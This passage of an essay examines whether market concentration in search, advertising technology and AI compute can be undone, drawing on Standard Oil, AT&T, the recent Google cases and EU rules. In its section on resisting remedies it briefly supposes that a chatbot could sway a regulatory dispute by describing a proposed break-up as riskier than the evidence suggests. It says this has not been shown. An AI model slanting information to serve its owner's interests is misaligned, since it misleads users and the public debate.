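Break-ups have had mixed results. An Ohio court ordered Standard Oil out of its trust in 1892, and the owners regrouped under a New Jersey company. The Supreme Court's 1911 order divided that company into 34, but each shareholder received shares in all of them, so the same people owned the supposed competitors for years. By 1911, new oil fields had already cut Standard's share of refining from about 90 per cent to under two-thirds. The break-up of AT&T did more. Its share of the long-distance market fell from about 90 per cent in 1984 to about half by the mid-1990s. But the seven local companies split from AT&T kept their monopolies for longer, and in 2005 one of them bought AT&T and took its name.

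American courts have recently refused twice to break up Google. In the search case, which began in October 2020, Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly through contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. Google pays more than $20 billion a year for these deals, according to Nylen's *Google to appeal U.S. court ruling of illegal monopoly in search*. The government asked Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but he refused because Google had not used Chrome to impose the illegal restraints (US District Court for the District of Columbia, *Memorandum Opinion*, 2025).

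For six years, Google may not sign exclusive contracts, and it must give qualified competitors some of its search index and data on users' behaviour. It must also supply them with search results while they build their own technology. Google may still pay to be the default search engine, because Mehta thought a ban would cripple some of the companies it pays.

These remedies took effect on 3 February 2026. In late May, Google still did not have to share any data, because nobody had settled the licence terms or the criteria for qualified competitors, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026). *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results* (Koenig, 2026) reports that in November the committee of experts overseeing the remedies told the court that Google could supply results to AI companies too, while preventing "grounding",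 which means basing a model's answers on search results.

Both sides have appealed. Google wants the whole ruling overturned or, failing that, AI companies denied access to its data. The states that joined the lawsuit want to ban Google from paying to be the default. Without a ban, they argue in a filing quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". The appeals court will hear the case in January 2027, the same month as the Federal Trade Commission's case against Meta (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*). The commission wanted Meta to sell Instagram and WhatsApp, but lost in November 2025 when a judge found that TikTok and YouTube had become real competitors.

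The second Google case concerns the software that sells advertising space on websites. Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google had illegally tied its auction exchange, AdX, to the program publishers use to manage their advertisements. In September 2026 she declined to make it sell AdX. National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case* sets out her reasons:

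- **Cause.** Under a 2001 ruling in a case against Microsoft, the government needs to show a "significant causal connection" between the illegal conduct and the monopoly. Brinkema thought lawful investment and acquisitions had contributed a great deal to Google's position.
- **Practicality.** AdX depends on Google systems with more than 100 million lines of code, and the government had not identified a viable buyer. Comparable migrations have taken five to eight years, whereas Google could carry out new rules of conduct within 15 months.

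Google must therefore end the tie, give rival software access to bids from AdX and accept a monitor for six years. These rules could have some effect, because the government's expert calculated that abolishing just one of Google's pricing policies would cut AdX's fee from 20 per cent to about 16.6 per cent. But Montoya (2026) argues in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* that the two rulings together change very little for Google's monopolies. Google has said it will appeal, so the case could go on for years.

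These cases take a normal amount of time by historical standards. The search case reached a ruling on remedies in just under five years, about as long as Standard Oil's took. The refusal to order a sale is a better sign that something has changed, because Standard Oil and AT&T each consisted of companies with their own staff and accounts, while AdX would have to be rebuilt before anyone else could run it. The causal test matters even more for compute, because a company that lawfully bought a quarter of the world's AI chips has done nothing illegal for an American court to correct.

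### European powers and the White House accord

The European Commission, by contrast, thought that the same conduct in Google's advertising business could be fixed only by the sale of part of the company's services (Constantin, 2026, *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*). But the Commission had not ordered such a sale when Brinkema ruled.

The European Commission has used the Digital Markets Act more actively. In July 2026 it ordered Google to share search data from January 2027, including with chatbots that offer search, and to open Android phones to rival AI assistants from July 2027. For example, users should be able to wake a rival assistant by voice, as they can now with "Hey Google", according to the Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). Unlike most earlier remedies, these orders apply to a new technology before Google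 dominates it. Google has asked the EU's General Court to annul the orders and to grant interim relief while the case continues, according to Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026).

A week later, the Commission fined Google €890 million, roughly one day of Alphabet's revenue, for favouring its own services in search results and restricting app developers. The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) sets out a larger threat, periodic penalties of up to 5 per cent of worldwide turnover if Google does not comply. The act also lets the Commission order a break-up after "systematic non-compliance", but that finding requires at least three decisions against a company within eight years, and the July fines came with two.

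The Commission may soon apply the act to owners of compute as well. The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) provisionally classed both companies' cloud services as gatekeepers, although neither meets the act's numerical thresholds. CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper* reported on 30 November that a final decision was due within weeks. If it confirms this, the two companies would have six months to comply with rules that make it easier for customers to leave. The rules would weaken the companies' power to keep customers but would not change who owns the chips.

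The EU's AI Act does even less about ownership. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models and order them to restrict or withdraw a dangerous one. If the Commission ordered a withdrawal, the developer could use the same chips for its next model.

The newest US measure is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce these promises, and they do not affect who owns the chips or the channels. Cooperation between the leading companies could even protect them from competing with one another. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) mentions a lawsuit alleging that leading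 AI developers coordinated to slow progress.

### Displacement and busts

New technologies have often ended a concentration without a court's help, but the owners of the telephone and cable television then became powerful themselves. Displacement works best when the old holder misses the new technology, as Western Union did when it gave up telephones in 1879, but Google did not miss chatbots. In his 2025 opinion, Mehta noted that no witness at the first trial had called generative AI a near-term threat to search engines, whereas the first witness at the remedies hearing put it at the centre of the case. He also found that no rival had yet taken market share from Google, and he designed the remedies partly to keep its dominance from spreading to AI.

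For compute, the most plausible displacement would come from good models that run on people's own devices. Personal computers did something similar to IBM's large machines in the 1980s. Models on personal devices would not help anyone who needs the most capable models, as long as those require a data centre.

The history of American railways suggests that a collapse in AI investment might increase the power of the largest companies, although many people expect it to do the reverse. After the panic of 1893, railways with about a quarter of the country's track went bankrupt. J. P. Morgan and other bankers reorganised and merged them, and by 1906 seven groups controlled about two-thirds of the track. The surviving companies came to own lines paid for by investors who had lost their money.

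A bust in AI would probably hurt companies that borrowed to buy chips, such as CoreWeave, before it hurt Google, which can pay for them from its advertising income. The survivors could then buy data centres cheaply. But chips, unlike railway tracks, lose most of their value within several years, so the buyers would mainly gain buildings and grid connections. Low prices could also help new companies that rent computing power. After the telecommunications crash of 2001, a surplus of optical fibre made it cheaper to start an internet business, even as ownership of the networks became more concentrated.

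### Changing leaders and stable owners

Leadership in AI models is easy to lose. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. From February 2024 through June 2026, the lead on this index changed hands 17 times, about once every seven weeks. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the leader by about four months. By comparison, Western Union and the BBC each kept their positions for decades.

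The number of times the lead changes shows how close the leaders are, but not how easily a newcomer can join them. If three companies are about equally good and each releases a new model every few months, the lead will change often even if nobody else can afford to compete. Counting how many developers have held the lead, and how many of them are recent arrivals, would measure openness better.

Neither count measures who owns the computers. OpenAI rents from Microsoft and Oracle, and Anthropic rents from Amazon and Google, so the lead can pass from OpenAI to Anthropic without any change in ownership. When Google takes the lead, it goes to a company that also rents computers to other developers. If two companies owned all the chips in a country and rented them to five developers who overtook one another every month, the HHI for chip ownership would still be at least 5,000.

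| Layer | Turnover | Main obstacle to a newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models | 17 changes of lead in 29 months | Cost of computing capacity |
| Search | Google near 90% for over a decade | Defaults and data on users |
| Ownership of AI chips | Largest owners much the same since 2024 | Capital, electricity and scarce chips |
| Machines for the finest circuits | ASML has always been the only maker | Know-how and suppliers |

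At recent growth rates, most of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2026 will come from chips sold that year. A newcomer with enough money could therefore have become a major owner quickly, as xAI did on a smaller scale. The same five companies have remained the largest because they keep buying most of the new chips, so the stability of their ownership is more significant than it would be if it came from old equipment.

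Turnover among models still limits the cloud owners in one way. An owner that mistreats a developer may lose it to another cloud, and customers using open-weight models can move to any cloud that has room. This competition protects developers and their customers unless the few owners all want the same thing, for instance because one government has instructed them all.

### Reasons this concentration might resist remedies

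Writers who expect the concentration to last point to three conditions that earlier holders mostly lacked. One is that a lead in AI might extend itself. A developer whose models do good research gets better models sooner, and these do the research faster still. If a rival automates its research in the same way, it follows the same path a few months later. The lag in months then stays constant, but it matters more as progress speeds up:

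| Time for a measured ability to double | Ability of a rival four months behind, as a share of the leader's |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 79% |
| 4 months | 50% |
| 1 month | 6% |

A short lag is therefore less reassuring than it looks. The lag could also grow if the leader kept its methods secret or bought up scarce chips, and shrink if rivals copied the leader. The frequent changes of lead are good evidence that no developer had pulled far ahead by mid-2026, but weaker evidence about the future. The index also covers only models that outsiders can test, so a developer that kept its best model for its own research could be further ahead than its score suggests.

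Another condition is that governments depend on the companies they would have to discipline. AT&T's history suggests that this dependence may not be enough to prevent a break-up. In 1981 the US defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, asked the Justice Department to drop its lawsuit against AT&T because the military relied on the company's network. The Justice Department continued the case, and AT&T was broken up within three years. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic in 2026 shows that a government can give up a supplier, at least when others are ready to replace it, but giving up Amazon, Microsoft and Google together would be far harder.

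Governments may also protect their own companies from foreign remedies. The EU's Digital Markets Act has angered Trump and complicated trade talks, according to The Business Times' *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny*. Yet his Justice Department tried to make Google sell AdX, its ad exchange. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that in July 2026 American enforcers asked the appeals court to stop Google from sharing its search revenue with Apple and others.

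The last condition is control over the debate about remedies, which has some precedent. British newspapers, unhappy with the news service the telegraph companies sold them, supported nationalisation. In the United States, most of the big papers belonged to the Associated Press, Western Union's ally, and the campaign for a public telegraph failed. The newspapers' interests probably influenced what readers learned about public ownership, though the two countries also differed in other ways.

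Companies that own a channel can also withdraw it during a dispute. In February 2021 Facebook blocked news for Australian users for about a week because of a bill that would make it pay publishers, and restored it after the government agreed to amendments. After Canada passed a similar law, Meta blocked news there from August 2023, but Canada kept the law. A chatbot could affect a dispute less visibly, by describing a proposed break-up as slightly riskier than the evidence suggests. Nobody has shown that a chatbot has done this. The Google cases have attracted years of critical coverage, and people could find much of it through Google.

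### When a position would count as durable

A holder's position counts as durable if it survives both a serious remedy and a change of technology, since either test alone is too easy to pass. Microsoft followed court-supervised rules of conduct from 2002 to 2011, and Windows still ran on about nine in ten personal computers for most of that time. Then people moved much of their computing to phones, where Microsoft failed. The company lost its control of the main operating system but survived, and later became the second-largest owner of AI chips. Anyone applying the test should therefore specify in advance which function the holder must still control.

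For Google, that function is answering people's questions. The search remedies run until early 2032, and by then chatbots may have replaced much of ordinary search. Suppose half of all questions go to chatbots by that time, and Google has 90 per cent of searches but only 20 per cent of chatbot questions. Its combined share would be 55 per cent, so it would have lost its old position even though its share of search hadn't changed. If its combined share were still near 90 per cent after rivals had used its data for several years, that would be strong evidence that its position is durable. The evidence would be stronger still if the appeals court had also banned payments for defaults, because the present remedies let Google outbid everyone for them.

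A similar test for compute would be whether the five largest owners still had about 70 per cent of capacity after a regulator forced them to sell data centres or share them with rivals, and after a new kind of chip or device became common. No regulator has yet tried such a remedy on them.
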